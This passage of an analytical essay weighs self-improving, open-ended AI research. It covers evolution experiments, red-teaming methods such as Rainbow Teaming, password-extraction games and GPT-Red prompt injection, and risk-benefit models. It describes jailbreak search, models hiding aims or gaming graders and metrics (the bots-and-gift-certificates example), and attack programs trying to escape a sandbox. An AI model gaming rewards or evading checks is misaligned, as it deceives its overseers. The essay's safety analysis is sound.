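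Under the self-indication assumption, we should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. The easy universe has about $10^{1000}$ times as many observers as the hard one, so $k=10^{1000}$ and the hard hypothesis becomes almost impossible to believe. Shulman and Bostrom note that this could outweigh even very strong evidence that intelligence is hard to evolve, and that some will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation.

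Other species provide evidence that doesn't depend on this choice. We were bound to find intelligence among our own ancestors, but not among octopuses. Our last common ancestor with them lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses evolved good memories and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately, so evolving a clever animal from one with a simple nervous system is probably not extraordinarily hard.

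Luck could still have played a large part in other steps of the evolution of intelligence. All these animals inherited a nervous system, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once, and none of them has reached human-level intelligence. Octopus or crow brains may also work in ways that evolution can't easily scale up. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many reasons why intelligence might be extremely hard to evolve, but is consistent with others.

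The selection effect weakens Clune's case that an AI-GA is feasible, but it strengthens his case that one would be informative. Researchers exist whether or not their simulation succeeds, so they can count the failures. Lenski's team recorded the 27 populations that never evolved EQU under full rewards, whereas nobody on a planet without intelligence could record that it had failed to evolve there. To benefit from this, researchers would have to publish every failed run, because a team that adjusted its AI-GA a thousand times and reported only the version that worked would recreate the selection effect.

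### Replaying life's tape

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked in 1989 what would happen if someone could rewind the history of life and let it run again. He thought small early differences would lead to very different forms of life, probably without humans. Bedau (1998), in *Philosophical Content and Method of Artificial Life*, proposed using computer simulations to examine such arguments. According to Bullock, Bedau believed a suitable simulation could settle Gould's question.

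Bullock thinks simulations are a legitimate way to develop theories but shouldn't count as data about the real world. He recounts a proposal by John Casti, who studies complex systems, to find out whether a Super Bowl result was a fluke by replaying the match many times in a video game. The results would describe the game's simulated teams, and would apply to the real ones only if the programmers had already understood what decides real matches.

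Silverman and Bullock (2004), in *Empiricism in Artificial Life*, discuss a related difficulty. Artificial life researchers hope to separate what is fundamental to life from the accidents of Earth's history, but critics doubt they can without first agreeing on a definition of life. Intelligence has the same problem, because Clune's rough definition of general AI would be too loose to determine which runs had succeeded, especially if the resulting minds were as alien as he expects.

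Researchers can at least rerun evolution in Avida. The 50 populations with full rewards started out identical and differed only in their random numbers. The 23 that evolved EQU took between 51 and 721 steps to reach it, and their first working versions used between 17 and 43 essential instructions. The route was unpredictable, as Gould would have expected, but nearly half the populations evolved the same function.

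They did so partly because Lenski's team had set a large reward for it. Evolution on Earth had no such preset rewards, and intelligence isn't always an advantage. Shulman and Bostrom point out that it can require more energy and slow an animal's childhood, and that learning is less useful to an animal likely to die young. A fairer replay would reward only survival and reproduction, and let researchers see how often the benefits of intelligence outweighed its drawbacks. They could begin with simpler abilities, such as memory or learning from a few examples, in worlds small enough to run hundreds of times. Such experiments would be affordable now, and would help to explain the early stages of intelligence even if nobody ever built an AI-GA.

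## Do open-ended methods make AI safer?

In his 2026 essay, Clune also argues that open-ended methods can make AI safer, because they find failures in leading models and help developers "automatically patch them". He cites three methods that he or colleagues at Recursive helped to create. All three are good at finding weaknesses. In two of the experiments, researchers also repaired the weaknesses they found, but one set of repairs was only partly effective against a new search, and the other wasn't tested with one.

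### Rainbow Teaming

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and red teams look for prompts that get around this training. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a program that searches only for the most harmful answer can keep returning to one successful type of attack and miss other weaknesses. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) used an archive to avoid this in *Rainbow Teaming*.

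Their archive worked like the one for walking robots, but each slot held a prompt that combined one of ten types of harm with one of ten styles of attack. In each round, a language model rewrote a stored prompt to fit a different slot, and the model under test answered it. Another model compared this answer with the answer to the prompt already in that slot, and the program kept the prompt that led to the less safe answer.

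After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in Rainbow Teaming's archive worked against small versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Larger versions of Llama 2 were no more resistant. The variety of the prompts seems to have helped. On a separate list of 100 harmful requests, Rainbow Teaming found working prompts for 41, while PAIR, an earlier method that attacks one request at a time, found them for 11. Both methods used the same model to write prompts, and PAIR produced twice as many prompts.

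Samvelyan and colleagues then trained the smallest Llama 2 chat model on 1,200 of the prompts, each paired with a safe refusal. The success rate on 300 others fell from 92% to 0.3%, or about one prompt. PAIR's attacks stopped working too, and the model's scores in mathematics and general knowledge barely changed.

The training blocked nearly all of the 300 test prompts, but those prompts came from earlier searches against the model before this training. When Samvelyan and colleagues reran the whole search on the retrained model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive worked as attacks. They expected further rounds of searching and training to help, but they reported only one.

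### Automated Capability Discovery

Rainbow Teaming needs people to list the types of harm in advance. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, tried to find abilities and failures that nobody had thought to test for. One model, the "scientist", is given a sample of earlier tasks from an archive and generates a new type of task, with instructions and a way to score the answers. If the task differs enough from its closest neighbours in the archive, a second model, the "subject", attempts it several times. The program records consistent successes as abilities and consistent failures as weaknesses.

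GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played both parts for 5,000 rounds and produced 1,330 new tasks, at about ten cents each. It solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed fairly well with the reviewers' own (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but they were slightly too high and less reliable on the hardest tasks. This weakness matters for safety because a new model's most worrying abilities are likely to be at the limit of what it can do.

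The map was also incomplete. About a fifth of the scientist's proposals were still new at the end of the run, and when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, it proposed kinds of task that GPT-4o had missed. If a developer runs this method and finds no dangerous ability, that is some evidence that the model has none, but it doesn't prove it.

Lu and colleagues suggest that developers could repair the failures, but did not try to do so themselves. They recommend using the method alongside other safety tests, and suggest that models could also train on the tasks to improve themselves. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) uses a scientist model to invent tasks in much the same way, but as part of a method for developing new expert models. Inventing tasks can evidently help both to map models' abilities and to increase them.

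### Foundation Model Self-Play

In *Foundation Model Self-Play*, Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) had a language model write competing programs for two sides of a game. In their safety experiment, the attacking program tries to make GPT-4o mini reveal a secret password, and the defending program tries to stop it. The game has seven levels of ready-made defences. Levels 1 and 2 don't check any messages, levels 3 and 4 check the model's replies, levels 5 and 6 check the attacker's messages, and level 7 combines all four checks.

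The researchers compared four ways of writing attack programs. These are the median success rates over four runs:

| Method | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive that rewards variety and success | 100% | 70% | 70% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Archive that rewards only variety | 100% | 25% | 80% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| No archive; improves the latest program | 100% | 70% | 60% | 95% | 60% | 0% |
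| No archive; never sees any results | 100% | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the gain came from giving the language model the results of its earlier attempts. The archive clearly helped only on level 6. No method succeeded on level 7, because an attack had to get past all the checks at once and no program combined the tricks that worked on each check.

Next, the language model wrote new defences, which Dharna and colleagues tested on 18 successful attack programs. The defences also had to answer harmless questions correctly, so they couldn't succeed by blocking everything. Within ten rounds, the model had written defences that stopped all 18 attacks, even under the method that didn't show it any results.

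Repairing the holes was therefore easier than finding them, at least in this game. But the 18 attackers were fixed, so the test can't show how well the defences would work against attackers that adapted to them. The repairs also left GPT-4o mini itself as easy to fool as before, because they were filters and instructions placed around the model.

### What developers use in 2026

Meta used Rainbow Teaming on Llama 3, and researchers still refer to it. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), for example, lists it among methods that reward varied attacks. AI companies don't publish all their tests, so some may use Clune's three methods privately. But the paper on OpenAI's GPT-Red, the best-documented system of this kind in 2026, cites none of the three.

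*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that trains against a group of defending models. The paper focuses on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in something like a web page or an email to take control of the AI agent reading it. In each round, the attacking model can change one item that the defender will read, and it can test drafts before submitting a final version. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes its original task. As each side improves, the other has to find new strategies.

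OpenAI spent about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning for one of its main models, and has used early versions of it to train each new main model since GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues report several tests of GPT-5.6, the newest model at the time:

- GPT-Red attacked it in scenarios that neither had trained on, and succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts. The real products have additional safeguards, but an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself might do better.
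- The model resisted every attack that people had written for a 2025 competition.
- On especially strong attacks and unfamiliar types of task, all kept out of its training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89%.

Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved", and the last result supports this. But the fixes also helped against new attacks, in a model that OpenAI was about to sell. This is better evidence for Clune's general claim than any of the experiments he cites.

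GPT-Red is weaker evidence for open-ended search in particular, because it learns by reinforcement learning and has no archive like Rainbow Teaming's. Variety among the defenders did matter, though. An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, while training against a group of different defenders pushed it to look for the particular weaknesses of each. Advocates of open-ended search had argued for years that variety matters.

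OpenAI also ran graphics chips for a total of more than 700,000 hours, equivalent to one chip running for 80 years, to search automatically for "universal jailbreaks", attacks that defeat GPT-5.6's safeguards across many kinds of request. It planned to continue automated red teaming after release, and to reproduce, fix and retest any weakness people reported.

### Can the repairs keep up?

Smaller studies in which attackers and defenders improve together give mixed results. In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026), a guard model trained this way blocked every attack from a method not used in its training. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) found that training against a more capable attacker produced a more robust defender, with almost no loss of general ability.

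The results in *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) are less reassuring because, although the defender improved a lot, the attacker improved almost as much. Before the two trained together, the attacker succeeded 55.81% of the time. Afterwards, the improved attacker succeeded 92.59% of the time against the original defender and 49.82% of the time against the improved one. A company whose attackers improved as fast as its defences would be only slightly safer than before.

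All these experiments also depend on a grader that can recognise a failure. A leaked password is easy to spot, but it is much harder to tell whether a model has hidden its real aims or behaved well only because it detected the test. Training against a poor grader could teach a model to hide its failures, as happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Clune's methods are still more likely than a fixed list of questions to find failures that nobody expected, which developers could then try to repair.

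### The same search can help attackers

Anyone with a copy of these programs can look for weaknesses and exploit them instead of reporting them. An attacker could also develop prompts on a free model and use them against a commercial one. Samvelyan and colleagues found that prompts developed against one model were, on average, about half as successful against others, and prompts developed against Llama 3 worked on GPT-4o 66% of the time.

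Attackers also need to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 works is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx63\%$$

A low failure rate in a test can still leave a lot of risk, even though real attempts are not independent and a company can block a user who keeps trying.

Dharna and colleagues accept that attackers could use their method. They argue that telling other researchers about this risk and encouraging work on safe versions is safer than pretending the risk doesn't exist, and they call for transparency and strong governance. They ran all their programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access, which blocked some attack programs that tried to download other AI models to help them.

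Careful developers have some advantages over attackers. They can search for flaws before they release a model, usually with far more computing power, and retrain the model when they find one. These advantages shrink when a company lets anyone download a model, because it can't repair the copies people already have.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

In the experiments with GPT-4o, Llama and GPT-5.6, people decided when the model would change, so they could stop and test each version. A self-improving system might change before testing was finished. If it produced a new version every day and a thorough search took a week, any version tested would be seven generations old by the time the results came in. Sheth and colleagues make this objection more generally.

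Advocates would answer that the tests can evolve too. Sheth and colleagues themselves suggest an open-ended overseer that develops alongside the system it monitors. But somebody would have to check the overseer, and the two systems might adapt to each other in ways that make the overseer worse at detecting new problems. GPT-Red's attackers had a similar weakness when they trained against only one defender.

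A simpler solution is to require each version of a system to pass a full set of tests before it builds its successor. Automatic methods would be valuable because they are faster and cheaper than human testers. Even so, the tests would slow self-improvement, and a company racing its competitors would be tempted to shorten them. Nobody has yet shown that Clune's three methods can keep up with a system that rewrites itself.

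### Is open-ended research essential for safety?

Hughes and colleagues make a stronger claim than Clune does. They argue that research into open-ended systems "will be essential to safely and beneficially deploy" any AI that is becoming more general and autonomous. They suspect that people won't be able to predict or prevent new kinds of failure, but will be able to solve them as they appear. A fixed set of safeguards would go out of date, so people and AI would have to keep finding and fixing problems. They want this joint system to be "anti-fragile", meaning that it gets stronger with each failure.

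The evidence partly supports the claim that open-ended methods make AI safer. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) notes that training on a fixed set of examples leaves a model vulnerable to attacks outside that set. Wallace and colleagues found in tests that defenders became more robust when they trained against an attacker that kept learning than against a fixed one. Safety work on capable models probably needs a search that continues for as long as people use them.

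GPT-Red's training, like AlphaGo's, counts as open-ended under Hughes and colleagues' broad definition, so it supports their claim but gives no special reason to build self-improving AI.

Some protections also need no search. An agent that has no access to a customer's bank details cannot leak them, however clever the attack. Such limits become a bigger drawback as AI becomes more autonomous, because an agent with few permissions can't do much useful work. Hughes and colleagues may therefore be right about very autonomous systems, but they don't compare open-ended research with the alternatives, which they would need to do to show that it is essential.

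Developers can already use Rainbow Teaming or GPT-Red's training method on a model no matter how it was built, so the safety benefit is so far a by-product. That benefit would be a reason to build self-improving AI only if building it produced safety tools that developers couldn't get in a less dangerous way.

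## How the advocates weighed benefits against risks

Clune concluded in 2019, and again in 2026, that the benefits of this research outweigh its dangers. He did not say either time how likely he thought a catastrophe was. Philosophers and economists have calculated how much risk is worth accepting in similar choices. Their answers range from almost any risk to almost none, mainly because they compare superintelligence with different alternatives and differ in whose interests they count.

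### Clune's argument in 2019

Clune gave three reasons to think an AI-GA would be more dangerous than AI built by hand. First, it might appear suddenly, because a program that had done little of interest could start improving quickly once someone combined the right components with enough computing power. The first scientist to succeed might not realise it until afterwards. Second, its makers would have less control over its values. Third, they would probably understand it less well, though he added that large hand-built networks may already be so hard to understand that the difference would not matter.

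His argument for going ahead has roughly this form:

1. On balance, new technology does more good than harm.
2. If AI-GAs are the fastest path to general AI, society will almost certainly follow it.
3. People who know about the path and its dangers can prepare for them.
4. Therefore the benefits of getting general AI sooner in this way outweigh the risks, and society should invest more in it.

The first premise is the only one that compares benefits with harms, and Clune immediately weakened it by adding that this technology "could prove an exception to the rule". The record of past inventions is also a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to study the record.

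The second and third premises are better reasons for publishing the idea than for building it. Clune offered them to explain why he wrote the paper, and warning people about a dangerous approach helps them prepare. But he also urged more researchers to pursue that approach. To justify this, he needed to show that getting general AI sooner is worth the extra danger, and he left the question of whether anyone should build general AI at all to other articles. He presented the conclusion as a personal judgment and wrote that very intelligent people disagreed with his decision to publish.

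### Creativity and control

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) imagined two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell one another. The free society would probably invent more, but its inventions might include better weapons. The controlled one might be too restricted to make much progress. Ecoffet and colleagues reached no verdict, did not know how to design a system with the most benefit and the least risk, and offered few confident recommendations.

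The advocates' discussion of evolution suggests why benefits and risks are hard to weigh against each other. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth, including justice, love and creativity, came from people going beyond what evolution rewarded. Sheth and colleagues used the same departure from evolution's rewards as a warning. The best and worst results of an open-ended search might depend on the same freedom. Anyone weighing the two should therefore not compare the benefits of an unrestricted search with the risks of a tightly controlled one.

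Hughes and colleagues wrote that a powerful open-ended system with unsolved safety problems is not beneficial, and that nobody should be trying to build one. This follows partly from their definition, under which a system is open-ended for people only if they can understand what it produces.

That rule is stricter than Clune's, because it excludes a dangerous system however large its benefits. But if some failures will show up only later, as Hughes and colleagues suspect, developers can't meet a safety condition in advance. They would still have to decide how much unknown danger to accept, which the rule doesn't specify.

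### The advocates' case in 2026

In his 2026 essay, Clune writes that the technology "is likely to be massively net beneficial". That claim could be true without justifying building the technology. Suppose superintelligence had a 90% chance of curing every disease and a 10% chance of killing everyone. It would probably do enormous good, but many people would refuse the gamble or want to wait for better odds. To weigh the two outcomes, Clune would have to say roughly how probable the bad one is and how much his company's work changes that probability.

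His second reason, that someone will build self-improving AI anyway, weakens his first, because the cures would then come anyway too.

Recursive CEO Richard Socher argued at a conference on December 7 that the risks are overblown (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Recursive CEO Richard Socher's 3 reasons self-improving AI won't end in apocalypse*).

Socher's first reason is that self-improvement has physical limits and human supervisors. Supply chains and limited computing power might hold back an army of robots, but they would do less to stop an AI that caused harm through software, using computers it already had. Recursive's staff supervise the AI by defining its rewards and the environments in which it improves. Socher's own cautionary tale illustrates that setting the rewards gives people less control than he suggests. In it, an AI told to raise a company's customer satisfaction score finds that the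 quickest way is to create a million bots that call the service line and give top ratings. When it is told that the callers must be real customers, it gives each of them a $1,000 gift certificate.

Socher next appeals to market incentives, saying that a company that has spent billions of dollars on an AI that does the wrong thing will turn it off. This is plausible if the company notices the failure, loses money from it and, as Lichtenberg adds, can still turn the AI off. The gift certificate case would probably meet all three conditions. An AI that made money for its owner by harming other people would not, because the owner would have little reason to stop it. Socher concedes that an AI asked to hack will keep getting better at it, and calls this "a major issue".

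Socher's third reason concerns proposals to slow down. He thinks a pause that every company joined would mainly help whoever was ahead, that other countries would not stop until they had taken the lead, and that enforcing a real ban would require totalitarian surveillance. These are serious objections to a pause, but they are not evidence about how large the risk is. Recursive would also have more to lose from a pause than the much larger companies it is trying to catch up with.

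### Small chances of success and small chances of disaster

In 2019 Clune drew different conclusions from a small chance of success and a small chance of catastrophe. He argued that a 1% to 5% chance of reaching general AI first was enough to earn AI-GAs a share of research funding. For the dangers, he compared the situation to a 1% chance that an asteroid would end civilisation within "a decade or ten", and wrote that people would be foolish not to begin discussing how to track the asteroid and prevent the disaster.

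The contrast is slightly unfair to Clune, who also called safety research on AI-GAs essential. But he did not propose what share of funding it should receive or what level of danger should halt work on AI-GAs.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from how much people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying. He calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified, even if future generations are given no weight. The right amount would also depend on how effectively the spending reduced the risk.

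The funding argument has a more basic limit. Let $q$ be the chance that AI-GA research produces general AI first, $B$ the benefit of getting it this way instead of another way, and $R$ the added harm. The expected result is

$$q\,(B-R)$$

Raising the chance of success, $q$, from 1% to 5% makes the expected result five times as large, but it can't turn a loss into a gain. If the harm $R$ is larger than the benefit $B$, research that is more likely to succeed is worse, because it is more likely to cause the harm. People therefore have to judge whether success would be good before its probability can help them decide how much to invest. Clune recognised this and made his funding argument conditional on the benefits outweighing the risks. By-products are an exception, since they don't depend on success.

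### Comparing this route with the alternative

To estimate $B$ and $R$, advocates have to ask what would happen without their research. If other companies will build superintelligence anyway, the general benefits would come with or without that research, so they cancel out of the comparison. The dangers Clune conceded in 2019 do not cancel in the same way, because he thought they were more likely with an AI-GA than on the manual path.

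Suppose the manual path would lead to superintelligence in 2040 with a 10% chance of human extinction, and self-improving AI would lead to it in 2038 with a 12% chance. If both brought the same cures, the faster path would add two years of cures and two percentage points of extinction risk. Clune weighs the whole value of superintelligence against the risks, and so credits self-improving AI with much more than those two years.

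The added risk may be smaller now than in 2019. Clune suggested then that internet data might help an AI-GA understand people, and today's self-improving systems start with language models. Open-ended methods could even reduce risk overall, as Clune hopes. But the more this research resembles ordinary AI development, the harder it is to claim benefits that ordinary development wouldn't bring.

### How much risk is one year worth?

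Even without good estimates of the risk, it is possible to calculate how much added risk an earlier arrival could justify. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writes that 170,000 people die every day, which comes to about 60 million a year. The world's population was 8.2 billion in 2024, according to the UN (2024). Let $D$ be the number of deaths a year, $t$ the number of years by which superintelligence arrives sooner, $c$ the share of deaths it prevents, and $N$ the number of people who would lose their lives in an extinction. The expected lives saved equal the expected lives lost when the added extinction risk is

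$$r^*=\frac{c\,D\,t}{N}$$

If superintelligence arrived one year sooner and prevented every death from its first day, this would be

$$\frac{60\ \text{million}}{8.2\ \text{billion}}\approx0.73\%$$

Bringing superintelligence forward by a year therefore offsets at most about 0.7 percentage points of added risk. A project that did so but added one percentage point of risk would save 60 million lives and cause 82 million deaths on average. In the example with two routes, arriving two years sooner would offset about 1.5 points, less than the two points of risk it would add.

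Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption | Added risk that breaks even, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One year sooner, every death prevented, only present people count | 0.73 |
| One month sooner | 0.06 |
| Ten years sooner | 7.3 |
| Only a 50% chance that the cures arrive | 0.37 |
| One death in ten prevented | 0.07 |
| Future people count too, and equal today's population in number | 0.37 |
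| Future people count too, and are 100 times as many | 0.007 |

New drugs would still have to go through trials, so the row with one death in ten may be closer to what would happen in the first few years than the row with every death. Advocates could reply that Recursive might save much more than a year. But as a small company among many well-funded rivals, it might save only a month, in which case almost any added risk would be too much.

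The calculation treats all deaths alike. If superintelligence cured diseases but did not slow ageing, many people it saved would be old and would gain only a few years, so the acceptable risk would be lower. The formula also treats a 1% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 1% of people. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, makes the same assumption, but he notes that many people consider extinction worse and so would accept less risk.

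### Counting future generations

Future people make such a difference because extinction would prevent all their lives, whereas most of them would lose nothing from a delay. Someone born in 2200 would have the cures whether superintelligence arrived in 2038 or 2040.

Bostrom made a similar argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He granted that delaying technology causes an immense loss if it postpones the settlement of space, because the stars' energy goes to waste in the meantime. But that energy will last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a tiny fraction of it, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that, from a utilitarian point of view, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, since one per cent of a billion years is ten million.

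Advocates have a good argument for moving faster if the world is dangerous without superintelligence. If war, engineered diseases and other threats carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove those threats, getting it a year sooner would justify up to 0.1 percentage points of added extinction risk from AI. This holds no matter how many future people are counted, because extinction from either cause would prevent the same future lives.

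*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) examines this kind of trade-off. In general, waiting makes sense as long as another year of safety work removes more risk than another year of ordinary dangers adds. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger gambles. The people who decide when to launch a superintelligence might therefore take more risk than is right for everyone else.

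### Bostrom's answer for people alive now

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom leaves future generations out and asks what would be best for people who already exist. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a heart condition that will kill the patient if untreated.

He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. If everyone kept the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, that would rise to about 1,400. With a probability $x$ that the launch kills everyone, it would increase life expectancy as long as

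$$(1-x)\times1400>40$$

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

A launch that raises average life expectancy is not necessarily worth the risk. By the same inequality, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of people would be worthwhile if the rest lived for 1,400 years, because the average would still rise from 40 years to 56. Bostrom partly addresses this in a later model, where each extra year is worth less to someone who already has many, which leads to longer waits. Recursive is also not choosing between superintelligence now and never, since other companies could launch one later.

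Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait while safety improves. Suppose the risk starts at $p_0$ and falls at a continuous rate $r$. People die at rate $m_0$ before a successful launch and $m_1$ after it. The delay that gives the longest average life is

$$t^*=\frac1r\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

The best delay is about eight months if the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, using Bostrom's death rates of $m_0=1/40$ and $m_1=1/1400$. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly.

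This result depends heavily on Bostrom's figure for the annual death rate, $m_0$. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but it also implies about 200 million deaths in the next year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today are not yet old, so most of their deaths are still decades away. With the actual current rate of about 0.76% and no other changes, the best delay grows from eight months to about 11 years. The true best delay would be slightly shorter, because the death rate will rise as today's population ages. Bostrom's model therefore exaggerates the harm of a short delay, even for someone who cares only about people alive now.

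He advises developing the capability quickly and then pausing before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so a pause of months or a few years at that stage could be much more useful than an earlier one. Advocates of self-improving AI might welcome the advice to develop quickly, but the pause requires developers to notice that they have reached superintelligence and stop there, and Clune warned that the maker of an AI-GA might not notice in time.

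Bostrom also describes a pause in which a company with a lead uses some of it for extra safety work. Socher's objection does not apply to this kind of pause, because it would reduce the company's lead rather than protect it. Bostrom adds that current leads are only a few months, so such a pause would be short.

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has been controversial. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads it as mostly an argument for rushing, a position he calls "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Bostrom replied to a critic in the paper's online discussion that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. He considers it one part of a larger moral judgment. His 2003 and 2026 papers are therefore compatible, but anyone who uses the 2026 paper to justify faster development has to explain why future people should count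 for so little.

### Jones on wealth and health

Clune lists both abundance and cures among the benefits, and Jones finds that these justify very different amounts of risk. In Jones's model, the economy grows by 2% a year without AI and 1% of people die each year. AI raises growth to 10%, but introducing it carries a one-time, immediate risk of extinction. Jones calculates the largest risk at which people would still be better off on average.

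The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists represent by a number called $\gamma$. When $\gamma=1$, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When $\gamma$ is 2 or more, well-being can't rise above a fixed limit, however much people consume. Jones and many other economists consider values above 1 more realistic.

| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
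|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle row, total well-being on the model's scale is 325 without AI, 342 with faster growth, and 458 with faster growth and a lower death rate. If AI only speeds up growth, the largest acceptable risk is $1-325/342$, or about 5%. If it also lowers the death rate, the largest acceptable risk rises to $1-325/458$, or 29%.

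Wealth therefore justifies little risk for people who are already comfortable. Jones (2025) remarks in lecture slides that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television. Longer lives can justify more risk, because they give people more time to enjoy what they have and because deaths from cancer and from AI are losses of the same kind. If Jones is right, Clune's case depends much more on the promised cures than on abundance.

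Abundance would matter more to the poor. In a simpler version of the model, AI adds 10% growth a year but carries a 2% annual risk of extinction. With $\gamma=2$, this trade is worthwhile only for people who value a year of life at less than five years of their consumption. The average American values it at six years and should refuse the trade, while someone who consumes half as much values it at 2.5 and should accept. Clune's appeal to the needs of people without healthy food or clean water is therefore a stronger argument than abundance in general, but only if those people receive a share of the new wealth.

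In Jones's model, if AI brings only wealth, giving future generations more weight reduces the acceptable risk, eventually to zero. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because Jones compares AI with never having AI, so refusing it would deprive every future generation of longer lives.

Advocates can't use these high figures if someone else will build superintelligence anyway. Suppose people in Jones's model could introduce the same AI a year later, with no risk of extinction. With $\gamma=2$ and a halved death rate, waiting would reduce total well-being only from 458 to 455, and the largest acceptable risk would fall from 29% to about 0.6%. That is close to the 0.7% from the simpler calculation, partly by coincidence, since the two calculations rest on different assumptions about deaths and the value of time.

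### The suffering of simulated creatures

None of these calculations includes the possible suffering of simulated creatures, a concern Clune raised in 2019. Animals suffered enormously during the evolution that led to human intelligence, and an algorithm that imitated evolution might make simulated creatures suffer too. He argued that a complete simulation of a human brain and body would probably feel what a real person feels, so other artificial agents might also have feelings once they were complex enough. He asked whether it would be ethical to run such an algorithm if the suffering were necessary for producing AI, or merely helpful, and whether to ban such research in favour of methods that avoid suffering.

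Clune listed "untold suffering in virtual agents" among the downsides but did not say how much weight he gave it, and he does not mention it in the 2026 essay. Bostrom sets aside the moral status of digital minds, which he considers relevant but harder to analyse.

Leaving out the possible suffering of simulated creatures amounts to assuming that they cannot suffer. If researchers ran 50 simulations with a billion creatures in each, and thought there was a 1% chance that such creatures could suffer, the expected number of sufferers would be 500 million. That figure can't be compared directly with human deaths, because a simulated life might be very short or its pain very slight. But the number grows with every run, so even a small probability of suffering could matter a great deal.

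The risk of suffering would arise mostly in the research that could best explain the origins of intelligence, since it would need many long runs in which simulated creatures compete and die. A system like the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't need such a simulation. Whether its language model could suffer is a separate question that applies equally to AI built by hand. Researchers could reduce the risk by using organisms as simple as Avida's, which are very unlikely to feel anything, but those organisms are also much too simple to show how general intelligence arises.
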